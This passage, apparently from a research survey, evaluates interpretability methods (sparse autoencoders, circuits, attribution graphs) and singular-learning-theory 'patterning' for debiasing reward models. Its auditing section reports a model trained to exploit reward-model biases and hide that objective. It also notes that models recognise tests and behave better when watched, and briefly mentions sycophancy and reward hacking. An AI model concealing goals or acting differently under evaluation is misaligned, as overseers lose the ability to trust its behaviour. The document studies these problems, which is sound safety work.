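Smaller experiments help explain why the loss drops suddenly when induction heads form. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reduces a minimal transformer to 19 effective parameters and finds that three of them make up the induction head. Training only those three produces the same sudden drop in loss, slightly earlier. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) forces one head to have the attention pattern of an induction head from the start of training. The loss then falls along a smooth exponential curve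 instead of dropping suddenly after a delay. The delay therefore seems to occur because the model has to learn several parts, each of little use until the others are in place.

### Are features directions?

The best evidence that networks represent features as directions comes from changing a direction and getting the expected effect. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) studies tasks such as turning singular nouns into plurals or naming a country's capital. When researchers take the vector for such a task from a few attention heads and add it to the model's activations on a prompt without examples, the model does the task. The UCLA experiment on bracket matching in Pythia-1B is even better evidence, because removing the directions that recorded open brackets did far more harm than removing random ones.

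These experiments show that some features are directions, but "Zoom In" made the claim about features in general. Some research suggests that networks also have features that no single direction can represent. For example, a network might arrange the days of the week in a circle, which requires a two-dimensional plane. Any two directions in that plane that aren't parallel would be enough to describe the circle completely, so it would make no sense to ask which directions are the network's real features.

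Researchers also have to know which direction to change. They use sparse autoencoders to find directions without deciding in advance what to look for.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes a list of activations h, turns it into a much longer list of feature strengths z, and tries to rebuild h from z:

z = σ(W·h + b),  ĥ = D·z + c.

The function σ sets most of the strengths to zero. A common version, called TopK, keeps only the k largest. Each column of D is one feature's direction. Training adjusts W, b, D and c to minimise

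‖h − ĥ‖² + α · (a penalty for using many features),

although TopK needs no penalty because it already limits the number. Nothing in this objective mentions what the network does with its activations. Researchers give the features names afterwards, usually by having a language model read texts on which each one is active.

The earlier example of superposition, with features A, B and C at 120 degrees from one another in a plane, illustrates this. Suppose the SAE has the same three directions and σ only sets negative values to zero. When only A is present, the SAE reconstructs the activations exactly. When A and B occur together, its estimate of each is half the true value, so ĥ is half of h and the squared error is ¼.

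If we add a fourth direction, halfway between A and B, and let the SAE use only its strongest feature, it can rebuild "A alone" and "A and B together" without error. This SAE is better by its own objective, but its feature for "A and B together" isn't one of the three we started with. A low reconstruction error therefore doesn't show that an SAE has found the network's own features.

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) made sparse autoencoders (SAEs) popular by showing that their features in Pythia-70M were easier to interpret than those from other methods. In 2025, researchers tested two further expectations. If SAEs reveal what a network has learned, they should find far less in an untrained network. And if there is one correct list of features, two SAEs trained on the same network should find mostly the same ones.

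### SAEs on networks that had learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on trained Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions with random weights. Some versions used Pythia's weights from before training. For others, they redrew every weight at random but kept the average and spread of each trained weight matrix. As a control, they fed the trained model random noise in place of each token.

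One study compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the activations of trained networks with SAEs trained on those of random networks. A language model wrote an explanation for each of 100 features from each SAE. A language model then used the explanation to judge whether the highlighted words in a text were the ones that activated the feature. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In many settings, the SAEs also reconstructed the activations of random networks about as well as those of trained ones.

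The explanations for random networks were accurate. Language is sparse, since any given word is absent from most sentences, and a random network preserves some of this sparsity. Its SAE can therefore find an accurate but uninteresting feature, such as one active only on a particular word. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, which suggests that they were more abstract. Features in random networks did not become more abstract from layer to layer.

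Heap and colleagues conclude that high scores don't show that an SAE has found something the network learned, but they don't claim that SAEs find nothing in trained networks. SAEs did score better on the trained network than on untrained ones in the smallest model, Pythia-70M, which *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* had also used. Earlier studies of a one-layer transformer and of transformers trained on chess had also found a clear difference between trained and untrained networks.

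### SAEs with different random seeds

The random seed determines an SAE's initial weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same network and the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other and counted the pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the encoder directions and the decoder directions. This threshold is generous because it allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees, while random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost perpendicular.

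Two SAEs with about 32,000 features each, trained on the same layer of Pythia-160M with different random seeds, shared 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. Adding more seeds slowly reduced the fraction of unshared features, but with nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one still appeared in none of the others. Many of the unshared features had good explanations, so researchers can't identify them just by looking for features that make no sense.

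SAEs that penalise the total strength of their features shared more features across seeds than TopK SAEs did, and earlier work on GPT-2 had reported that more than 90% of features were shared. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) also found its training runs robust to a change of seed. Longer training increased the overlap, but larger SAEs reduced it, which is worrying because researchers had hoped that larger SAEs would come closer to a complete list of the model's features.

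Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more favourable results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and calculated how often each feature in one SAE reappeared in the other 95. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of them, though most features reappeared in either nearly all or almost none. This figure isn't directly comparable with those of Paulo and Belrose, who studied other networks and required the encoder directions to match as well.

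Removing the unstable features also did much less damage to the model's predictions than removing the stable ones. This was true even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features, to make the comparison fair, because these were active less than half as often. Many unstable features responded to superficial things such as punctuation or fragments of words.

Gerasimov and colleagues argue that the unstable features aren't just noise. Individually they change from seed to seed, but together they span roughly the same region of activation space, as different pairs of arrows can span the same plane. However, the region has an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole space, and any two regions that large would overlap a good deal. A classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one SAE worked almost equally well on another, which is better evidence.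 This would support the claim that the regions are reproducible, but not that each SAE feature is one of the network's basic units. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating SAE features as a useful way to divide up the activations. SAEs could still be worth using for that purpose if they do better than simpler methods.

### Do networks store features in superposition?

Small networks can represent features in superposition, as the polygons in Chen and colleagues' toy model show. In language models, researchers usually infer superposition because most neurons respond to several unrelated things and sparse autoencoders can rebuild activations from sparse features. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* adds that attention heads also have multiple roles.

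Both facts have other possible explanations. Neurons in a random network can respond to unrelated things by accident. Heap and colleagues also show why an SAE might succeed without any learned superposition. Suppose the inputs to a network are already in superposition, so that h = D·z, with few entries of z active at a time. An untrained layer that multiplies them by a random matrix W gives

W·h = (W·D)·z,

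so the same sparse features are still there, in new directions. In further experiments, random networks with a nonlinear step even made word representations look sparser than before. Heap and colleagues don't know how much of their main result this explains.

Researchers have yet to put superposition to a severe test in a large model. Superposition works badly when features coincide, so the theory implies that features that often occur together should interfere with each other less than features that don't. To test this, researchers would need a list of features they could trust, and the experiments with different seeds show that they don't have one.

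### Do features combine into circuits?

A list of features would describe a network's activations at each layer but not how the network computes them from the previous layer's. *Understanding AI from the Inside* presents circuits as a way to explain this computation and notes that there are others. For example, researchers in the 1990s described small recurrent networks as machines that move between a limited number of states.

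Claims about circuits have passed some hard tests, including Olah and colleagues' handwritten curve detector. Other researchers discovered that a small transformer does modular addition with a Fourier transform, which is not apparent from its outputs. It is much less clear that a behaviour has only one correct circuit.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this with networks small enough to check nearly every possibility. The main example computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Among several ways to do this, a network could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. It could also check whether only the first is 1, check whether only the second is, and accept either. These methods give the same answers through different computations. When both inputs are 1, for example, the first method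 finds that at least one input is 1 and that both are, while both checks in the second method fail.

Méloux and colleagues studied a network that computes XOR and has two hidden layers of three neurons each. Researchers usually look for a part of a network that reproduces its behaviour and then interpret that part. In this network, 85 parts computed XOR perfectly by themselves, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations in total. Researchers can also start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. They test a match by changing a value in the algorithm, making the corresponding change in the network, and checking that the outputs still agree. Méloux and colleagues tested only two candidate algorithms this way and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

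| Hidden neurons per layer | Median explanations, starting from a circuit | Median matches, starting from an algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

Every network in these experiments had more than one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of interpretations, but only up to four tasks. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

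The totals exaggerate the problem somewhat. Two circuits count separately even if they differ by one neuron that does very little, and XOR has only four possible inputs, so it is easy for a circuit to match. But even choosing the simplest circuits left more than one explanation. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may be different, but point out that someone would have to show why.

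There is evidence of a related problem in larger models. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that circuit-finding methods can return substantially different circuits when researchers swap their examples for equivalent ones, and that one method's circuits for transformers changed markedly when researchers paraphrased the prompts. This could be a fault of the methods rather than a sign that several circuits are equally correct. Either way, researchers can't assume that a circuit that works is the one the model uses.

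Méloux and colleagues suggest that this might not matter if an explanation is good enough to predict or control the model. That is reasonable for familiar inputs, but two explanations that give the same predictions on every tested input may give different predictions on a new one.

### Attribution graphs

In 2025, Anthropic researchers tried to trace circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a deployed model. Willison (2025) describes their two papers in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*. An *attribution graph* traces the chain of features that leads a model from one prompt to one output. The researchers found, for instance, that the model used similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages.

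"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" estimates that attribution graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are among the successes. The researchers judged for themselves what was satisfying, since nobody knows the correct explanation for any of the prompts. They also chose the prompts, so the estimate doesn't mean that they could explain a quarter of what the model does.

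Even a successful attribution graph contains error terms for whatever its features fail to reproduce, and people have to group and name the features by hand. The forum post *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* automates the grouping and tests it on two circuits for recalling capital cities. The average "replacement" score was 0.53, so only about half of the influence from prompt to output ran through the chosen features. A more lenient score, "completeness", was 0.83. Each graph also explains only one output, so researchers need many graphs to show that a model has a general mechanism.

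### Representations that a model can put into words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2026) uses a different method to find directions, called the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (Bownds, 2026) explains that the lens measures how activations affect what the model eventually says, averaged over many contexts. If the lens gives the direction j for the word "Paris", then a small change Δ in the activations changes the model's tendency to say "Paris" by about j · Δ on average.

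This avoids one weakness of SAEs, because each direction is defined partly by its effect on the model's output. But a rate of change describes only small changes, and an average can hide a direction whose effect varies from one context to another. The lens can also miss anything that affects the model's behaviour without making the model more likely to say a particular word.

Gurnee and colleagues call the set of representations found this way the J-space. They argue that it works somewhat like the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe underlies conscious access in the brain. On their account, the model can report the contents of the J-space and reason with them, while most of its other processing is automatic. If this is right, the J-space would be especially useful to people who want to know what a model is reasoning about.

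The claim about a workspace in Claude is too new to call confirmed. Anthropic invited outside experts to comment, including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop global workspace theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Dehaene and Naccache say the report was still changing while they discussed it with one of the researchers, partly because of their questions. That probably improved the report, but it means their commentary wasn't an independent test. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model and says the results don't settle whether Claude has subjective experiences.

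### Do the same features and circuits recur?

Induction heads are the best evidence that different models learn similar mechanisms. Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers and found that induction heads formed in those with at least two layers. Yin and Steinhardt found both induction heads and function vector heads in all 12 of their models. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, other researchers have matched SAE features between language models with different architectures.

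However, a circuit can recur across models without being equally important in each. Induction heads and function vector heads contributed about equally to few-shot learning in the smallest model Yin and Steinhardt tested, but not in the larger ones. They see this as a challenge to strong versions of the claim. Researchers who study a circuit in a small model because the model is easier to understand therefore need to check that the circuit does the same job in a large one.

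Which circuits form also depends on the training data. Aoyama and colleagues found that induction heads did not form in models trained on texts of 16 tokens or fewer, which contain few repeated pairs of words. Most language models are trained on similar text, which may explain some of the similarity between their circuits.

Researchers can't yet use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to determine how far features recur across networks. If two SAEs trained on the same network yield different features, then getting different features from SAEs trained on two different networks doesn't show that the networks differ.

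### Claims and outcomes

| Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Induction heads form suddenly in transformers with at least two layers | **Confirmed** in many models, if the training text has enough repetition |
| They produce most in-context learning in small attention-only models | **Confirmed** by ablation |
| They produce most in-context learning in large models | **Failed** for few-shot learning; still plausible for the advantage of later tokens over earlier ones |
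| Networks represent features as directions | **Mixed**: confirmed for some features by intervention, doubtful as a rule for all |
| A high interpretability score shows that an SAE has found something the network learned | **Failed**: random networks can score about as well |
| SAEs recover one correct list of features | **Failed** for TopK SAEs: 30% shared in Llama 3 8B, though the stable features matter most |
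| Networks store features in superposition | **Mixed**: confirmed in toy models, indirect evidence in language models |
| Features combine into circuits that people can understand | **Mixed**: several good examples, and satisfying graphs for about a quarter of prompts in Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Each behaviour has one correct circuit | **Failed** in very small networks, unresolved in large ones |
| Similar features and circuits recur across networks | **Mixed**: confirmed for induction heads, whose importance changes with size |
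| Language models have something like a global workspace | **Mixed**: early evidence, mostly from the group that proposed it |

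## Has either programme beaten simpler methods on a safety task?

Neither programme has yet beaten a well-tuned simple method directly on a safety task. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) lost most of the comparisons researchers ran in 2025. The best practical result of singular learning theory is a way to make reward models less biased, but its developers compared it with only one simple method, which they hadn't tuned. Both programmes have still produced useful results. The value of each result depends on the baseline, the margin, who ran the test, and whether the theory explains why the method worked.

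### Sparse autoencoders against probes and prompts

The usual alternative to an SAE is a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of a network's activations that researchers fit to labelled examples. A probe detects only the property it was fitted to, but it takes little compute and is easy to check.

*Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. The work came from a Google DeepMind team that had developed SAEs. Linear probes were nearly perfect, even on kinds of message absent from the training examples. A classifier that used a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training examples. One that used about twenty features could, but it did clearly worse on the new kinds of message. A probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations also did worse than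 one trained on the original activations, which suggests that the SAE had discarded information the probe needed.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used a fairer design in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. A method that loses on average can still be worth keeping for the cases where it wins, so they asked whether a researcher who already had several ordinary classifiers would gain by adding SAE-based ones and choosing the best using held-out data. They tried 113 classification tasks, including versions with few examples, wrong labels or shifted test data, where an SAE might be expected to help. The SAE-based classifiers won on some individual tasks, but adding them gave no consistent overall advantage.

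*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) also tested control, by trying to make two Gemma 2 models include a given concept in their answers. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, and SAEs were not competitive. SAEs also did worse than other methods at detecting concepts. One of the best detection methods was to subtract the model's average activations on text without the concept from its average on text with it.

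These results are strong evidence against using SAEs where someone can name the target and label examples of it. They are weaker evidence on whether SAEs can find things nobody thought to look for, which is the main reason for building them. A probe for harmful intent can't detect a different problem in the model.

### The auditing game and the system cards

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to exploit the biases of reward models, which score answers during training, and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective using a mixture of SAEs, behavioural tests and searches of the data. The fourth team could only chat with the model and did not find the objective.

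The exercise shows that an audit can uncover a planted objective, but not how much interpretability contributed, because the successful teams had the training data as well as the weights. To measure that contribution, researchers would have to give some teams the same access without the interpretability tools. They would also need more teams, because even if access made no difference and every team had a 75% chance of success, there would be about an 11% chance that these three succeeded and the fourth failed.

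Developers have also begun to use interpretability on models they intend to release. Anthropic now includes interpretability evidence in its system cards, and the 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 illustrates what the methods might add. Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal representations connected with this recognition, the model misbehaved somewhat more often.

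No purely behavioural test can do quite the same thing, so this is a better case for interpretability than harmful-intent detection. But the developer ran the test on its own model, and the experiment needs only a direction that represents the recognition, which researchers might also find by subtracting averages.

### How patterning chooses training data

Susceptibilities predict how a network responds to a change in its data. Researchers in singular learning theory have reversed this process in a method called *patterning*, which starts from a desired response and calculates how much weight each training example should get to produce it.

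Write χ for the table of susceptibilities, with a row for each measured quantity and a column for each training example, and dμ for the list of desired changes. Apart from constants, the problem is to find changes in weight s for which χs = dμ. With many more examples than quantities, there are many solutions. *Patterning* uses the one with the smallest sum of squares,

s = χᵀ(χχᵀ)⁻¹dμ.

Suppose a researcher wants to raise one loss by 1 and lower another by 1, and has three training examples:

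| Example | Effect of more weight on the first loss | Effect on the second loss | Change in weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | +1 | −0.5 |
| B | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| C | +1 | −1 | +0.5 |

The researcher lowers the weight of example A, which hinders both aims, and raises the weight of C, which helps both. B helps with one aim and harms the other equally, so its weight stays the same. The researcher then trains a new network on the reweighted data. The calculation is exact only for very small changes, so experiments have to test whether it still works for changes large enough to be useful.

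### The experiments on small models

The first target was the induction circuit in the 3-million-parameter language model that Hoogland and colleagues had studied. The researchers measured the susceptibilities of the model's 16 attention heads to individual tokens and found that the second principal component of these measurements linked repeated phrases in the text to the induction circuit. They then gave the tokens most strongly associated with that component 0, 1, 2 or 4 times their usual weight and trained four new models at each setting.

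Removing the tokens almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming. Giving them more weight made the heads form sooner, and models at the highest weighting often had three induction heads instead of the usual one or two. As a side effect, removing the tokens changed the heads' responses to numbers and word endings.

The control was ordinary training, so the experiment shows that the intervention works but not that it requires susceptibilities. Aoyama and colleagues had already linked induction heads to repeated pairs of words, so a program that searches for such pairs could have found the relevant tokens. *Patterning* also describes two experiments in which the researchers edited the text by hand. Shortening long runs of spaces disrupted one of the model's internal groupings of tokens, and adding long runs of closing curly brackets created a similar grouping. Someone who already understands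 a structure may not need the equation to change it.

The second target was harder to reach by hand. A small transformer had to classify strings of brackets as correctly nested or not. The training data left out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order. A network could therefore classify every training example correctly either by checking the nesting or by just counting the brackets. Testing it on the omitted strings shows which method it learned, because a network that only counts accepts them.

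Both methods fit the training data perfectly, so the free energy formula favours the one with the lower local learning coefficient (LLC). The researchers looked for training examples that would raise one method's LLC more than the other's, and found two types. "Almost nested" strings, such as "(())))", are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end, and should make nesting more complex. "Almost equal" strings have either two extra opening brackets or two extra closing brackets, and for most of their length more brackets have been closed than opened. They should make counting more complex.

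The researchers trained 100 networks on each of three data sets:

| Training data | Intended effect | Average accuracy on the omitted strings |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 31.0% |
| More "almost nested" strings | Favour counting | 0.4% |
| More "almost equal" strings | Favour nesting | 49.7% |

Both changes had the intended effect on behaviour, which is impressive because counting and nesting give the same answer on every added string. But only the first changed the LLC as predicted, raising it for networks that check nesting and hardly affecting it for those that count. The "almost equal" strings should have raised the LLC of networks that count, but they lowered it for all networks, especially those that check nesting. The researchers suggest that the change in the data may have been too large for the linear approximation.

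An obvious simpler method is to add some of the omitted strings with the right labels. The researchers ruled this out because in a realistic case nobody would know which inputs separate the good solution from the bad one. But they needed that knowledge themselves, because they measured the two sets of susceptibilities using 30 trained networks whose accuracy on the omitted strings they already knew. The experiment is good evidence that training data can be used to select an algorithm indirectly. To be useful for alignment, the method would have to work when nobody can make or recognise an example of each solution.

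### Removing bias from reward models

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) moved to a much larger model and a practical problem. Developers train a reward model on pairs of answers in which people have marked their preference, then use its scores to train a language model. In open data sets, the preferred answer is the longer one 56% to 63% of the time. Reward models exaggerate this mild tendency, and language models learn to exploit it by writing long, heavily formatted answers.

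The researchers used Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, and 74,508 preference pairs. They measured the bias with RM-Bench, a set of 1,327 prompts with right and wrong answers rewritten in plainer and fancier styles. The right answer is fancier in Easy comparisons, the styles match in Normal ones, and the wrong answer is fancier in Hard ones. A reward model that ignored style would do about equally well on all three. The researchers used patterning to target a higher loss on Easy, a lower one on Hard and a slightly lower one on Normal, then retrained the model with the resulting data weights. A second version set separate targets for chat, code, mathematics and two kinds of safety question, for a total of 15 losses.

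| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Patterning, 3 losses | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Patterning, 15 losses | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

The figures are percentages, averaged over five training runs. With three losses, the gap between Easy and Hard fell from 45.2 points to 17.0. The lower score on Easy isn't a failure in itself, because part of the original score came from ordinary training rewarding style. But overall accuracy stayed about the same, so the model didn't get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. With 15 losses, the overall score rose slightly, but the score on RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models, fell by 4.3 points.

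The average also hides large differences between subjects. On chat questions, patterning with three losses brought accuracy on Easy and Hard to almost the same level, about 66%, but it made no difference on code. On harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, accuracy on Easy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. The retrained model often preferred a short refusal to a longer, helpful answer.

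Wang and colleagues traced this last failure to 2,112 training pairs in which people had preferred an answer to a refusal less than half its length. Patterning had given these pairs an average weight of 0.27. More than a quarter of the weights were negative, and for those pairs the researchers had swapped the preferred and rejected answers. When they reset all 2,112 weights to 1 and trained again, the 44-point loss shrank to 13 points, and the improvement on Hard remained. This supports their explanation, because the reset could easily have failed to reduce the loss. Being able to find and repair such a fault is an advantage of the method, although any method that weights each training pair would allow the same kind of check.

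### What was patterning compared with?

*Patterning in Practice* compares its results with those of SteerRM, which suppresses formatting-related SAE features while the reward model runs. SteerRM's best gain on Hard was 10.3 points in its main version and 13.2 points when its developers used RM-Bench samples to choose the features. Patterning, which also relied on RM-Bench, gained 14.2 points (standard error 1.2).

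A difference of one point is too small to establish a winner. Wang and colleagues also took SteerRM's figures from its developers' paper, which tested different reward models. Patterning with 15 losses changed the Easy, Hard and overall scores by −5.6, +10.2 and +1.7 points, almost the same as SteerRM's main result of −5.5, +10.3 and +1.6. SteerRM needs no retraining, whereas computing the susceptibilities for patterning took about 2,000 hours on B200 processors, some of Nvidia's most powerful chips. SteerRM is also a practical success for mechanistic interpretability, on a task where SAEs had a known target.

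Wang and colleagues ran only one simple baseline themselves, which reweights pairs by length alone. In a single run, it raised Hard by 30.0 points but lowered Easy by 41.3 and RewardBench 2 by 9.4. In the same comparison, patterning raised Hard by 12.2 points and lowered RewardBench 2 by 1.5.

This baseline was bound to overshoot. It gives each pair a weight of 0.966 − 2.47z, where z is the number of standard deviations by which the preferred answer's length advantage exceeds the average. The weight becomes negative when z exceeds about 0.4, so the baseline reversed people's preferences for every pair between that point and z = 1, where the researchers stopped applying it. If its effects shrank in proportion to its strength, a version about 40% as strong would match patterning's gain on Hard and lower RewardBench 2 by about 3.8 points. Patterning would still win, but by much less. The effects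 may not be proportional, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that tuning the baseline might produce a better balance. They ran it only to rule out a trivial explanation of their result.

Better data produces far larger improvements. *Patterning in Practice* also quotes results for Skywork-Reward-V2, a series of reward models whose developers selected 26 million preference pairs, about 350 times as many as Wang and colleagues used. The smallest model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, a fifteenth as many as Gemma 2 9B, scores 54.8% on Hard, close to patterning's 56.6%, and 90.3% on Easy. A version with 8 billion parameters scores 86.5% on Hard. The comparison isn't fair to patterning, because good preference data is expensive and developers could use patterning on the larger data set too. But a developer who can afford the data has little reason to choose patterning instead.

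Patterning's best practical advantage may be that its weights can be reused. Weights from Gemma 2 9B raised the Hard score by 16.0 points in the 2-billion-parameter version and 13.6 in the 27-billion-parameter version, without new susceptibility measurements. SteerRM gained 5.7 points on a reward model built from the 2-billion-parameter version. On Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the reused weights gained 2.8 points, with a standard error of 1.6, while SteerRM gained 9.2 on a reward model of the same type.

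All these results come from the developers of patterning, who are now at Resolution. They used RM-Bench both to choose the weights and to measure the improvement, and they consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings. An independent group could make the result much more convincing by testing the published settings on a benchmark the developers had not used.

### Did patterning need singular learning theory?

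The central equation of patterning, which expresses a rate of change as a covariance, comes from statistical physics and holds for both regular and singular models. Singular learning theory provides a proof that the estimated susceptibilities become accurate in a suitable limit. Wang and colleagues say that their sampling isn't well understood theoretically and that their changes to the data were too large to guarantee a linear response. They regard the method's success with such large changes as an empirical finding rather than a consequence of the theory.

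Their sampler settings also suggest a simpler rival. They set nβ, the weight of the data, to 300 and the stiffness of the spring to 50,000. The spring therefore limits the sampler's movement more than the data do in any direction where the curvature is below about 170. If nearly all directions are like this, the samples scatter almost evenly around the trained network. And if the losses are close to straight lines over such short distances, the covariance between two losses is roughly

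(gradient of the first · gradient of the second) / 50,000.

Patterning would then mostly favour training pairs whose gradients point the same way as the benchmark's, and researchers can compute gradients without sampling. Wang and colleagues discuss influence functions, an older family of methods for tracing a model's behaviour to its training examples, but do not run one as a baseline. If a gradient-based method did equally well, patterning would still be useful, but its success would be very little evidence for singular learning theory.

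### The projects with the UK AI Security Institute

The project on memorised test answers could have given the learning coefficient a clear practical use. The obvious baseline would have been to rewrite the questions and see whether the model's score drops. But Timaeus never published the study, so there is no result to compare with that baseline. The code repository *lsoc psych* cites Carroll's 2025 *Psychometrics for Pythia*, which connects evaluations with singular learning theory. It may be related to the Timaeus project, but the connection isn't clear.

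The project on weight theft led to *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025), written with funding from the institute, where Lau was on staff. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, two people who share a singular model can encode n data points with an overhead of about λ log n compared with the best possible code. This extends a classical result for regular models, whose overhead is (d/2) log n for d parameters.

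A thief, however, would want to compress the network's weights, not its data. A common way is *quantisation*, which rounds each weight to one of a limited number of values. Urdshals and colleagues give an informal argument that a network whose loss may rise by ε needs about

(λ/d) · log₂(1/ε)

bits per weight. A network with a lower λ should therefore survive rougher rounding. The argument compares volumes, and doesn't show that the rounded weights actually stay inside the low-loss region. It also leaves out constants that matter in practice. The experiments allowed the loss to rise by 0.5, for which log₂(1/ε) is 1. As λ can't exceed d/2, the formula then gives at most half a bit per weight, which can't be a literal estimate of the storage needed.

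Urdshals and colleagues tested the relationship in Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. As training progressed, the estimated LLC rose and the models needed more rounding levels. Over a large part of training, a straight line relating the two accounted for 98% of the variation. The researchers treat this as an independent check on LLC estimates in models whose true λ is unknown.

The check is weaker than the 98% figure makes it look. The fit leaves out some training checkpoints. It also relates the LLC to the number of rounding levels, whereas the formula relates it to the number of bits, the logarithm of that number. The two relationships can look alike over a short range. More importantly, many quantities rise or fall steadily during training. In the UCLA survey of Pythia-1B, the LLC estimates were almost a mirror image of the loss, so the loss might have predicted compressibility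 just as well. Urdshals and colleagues tried several ways of compressing the models, but comparing the LLC with other predictors would have been more informative.

The paper describes its results as a path towards evaluating the limits of compression. A developer can't yet use them to work out how small a stolen model could become. The loss tolerance is also generous for that purpose, because a rise of 0.5 means the model typically gives each correct token only about 61% as much probability as before.

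### Are baselines unfair to young methods?

Supporters of a young method can reasonably object that it is competing with tools that engineers have improved for decades. Linear classifiers are much older than SAEs, and prompting benefits from the work developers put into making models follow instructions. Some methods that lost their first comparisons became useful later. The choice of task can also favour the baseline. A test with labelled examples suits a probe, and a test for length bias suits a method that measures length.

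But a developer deciding whether to release a model can use only the methods that exist. If a probe catches more harmful messages than an SAE does, using the SAE instead exposes people to harm for the sake of research that might be useful later. The SAE may still deserve research funding, but a developer shouldn't rely on it. Laudan's distinction between pursuing a theory and accepting it applies to methods too.

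The two sides disagree more about whether an early loss predicts later ones than about baselines. Supporters would have a stronger case if they could name a task on which their method should win and explain why the simpler method can't improve in the same way. SAE researchers can point to the search for unknown problems as such a task. Wang and colleagues argue that a length penalty works only if someone has identified length as the problem, whereas patterning can in principle correct any bias a benchmark can measure. They also argue that people can't shape data very precisely by intuition, and that a method driven by measurement should scale better.

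Wang and colleagues mention sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter its users, and reward hacking, its tendency to earn high scores without doing what people wanted. Both are harder to separate from good answers than length is, so a simple correction might fail and patterning might be worth the extra effort. But patterning would also face a new difficulty, because it needs a benchmark that isolates the fault. On such a task, they could give a gradient-based method and a hand-designed correction the same tuning time and the same 2,000 processor-hours as patterning, and see whether patterning still performed better.

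## Why have researchers abandoned or redirected such programmes?

Researchers who gave up a line of work have more often cited slow progress or a better alternative than a failed prediction. Google DeepMind's interpretability team came closest to acting on a failed prediction when it reduced its work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in March 2025. Nine months later it announced that it had given up the goal of complete reverse-engineering, mainly because simpler approaches looked more useful. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in AI alignment, dropped its main research programme in 2020 because progress was too slow, and later prioritised policy and communication.

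### DeepMind's test for sparse autoencoders

Nobody has a list of the true features of a language model, so Smith and colleagues couldn't check an SAE's features against one. Their working assumption was that if SAEs were eventually going to help with ambitious goals such as detecting deception, they should already make something possible that other methods don't. The team looked for a task that it could score objectively, that people outside interpretability cared about, and on which SAEs might outperform other methods.

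The researchers tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on detecting harmful requests of unfamiliar kinds. They expected a classifier built from a few interpretable features to ignore accidental patterns in the training data and so generalise better to new kinds of request, but ordinary linear probes outperformed it. They suspected that their SAEs had seen too little conversation, so they trained them on chat data, but this closed only about half of the performance gap.

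The team had decided in advance that SAEs would succeed if they beat the probe, or came close to it while working in a clearly different way. It had not announced what it would do if they failed. Smith and colleagues called the result disheartening but not enough by itself to change direction. They also relied on work such as Kantamneni and colleagues' study of classification, and on other groups' poor results in steering models and removing knowledge from them. Any one of these tasks might have been a bad choice for SAEs, but convincing wins should not have been so hard to find if SAEs were the great advance people had hoped for.

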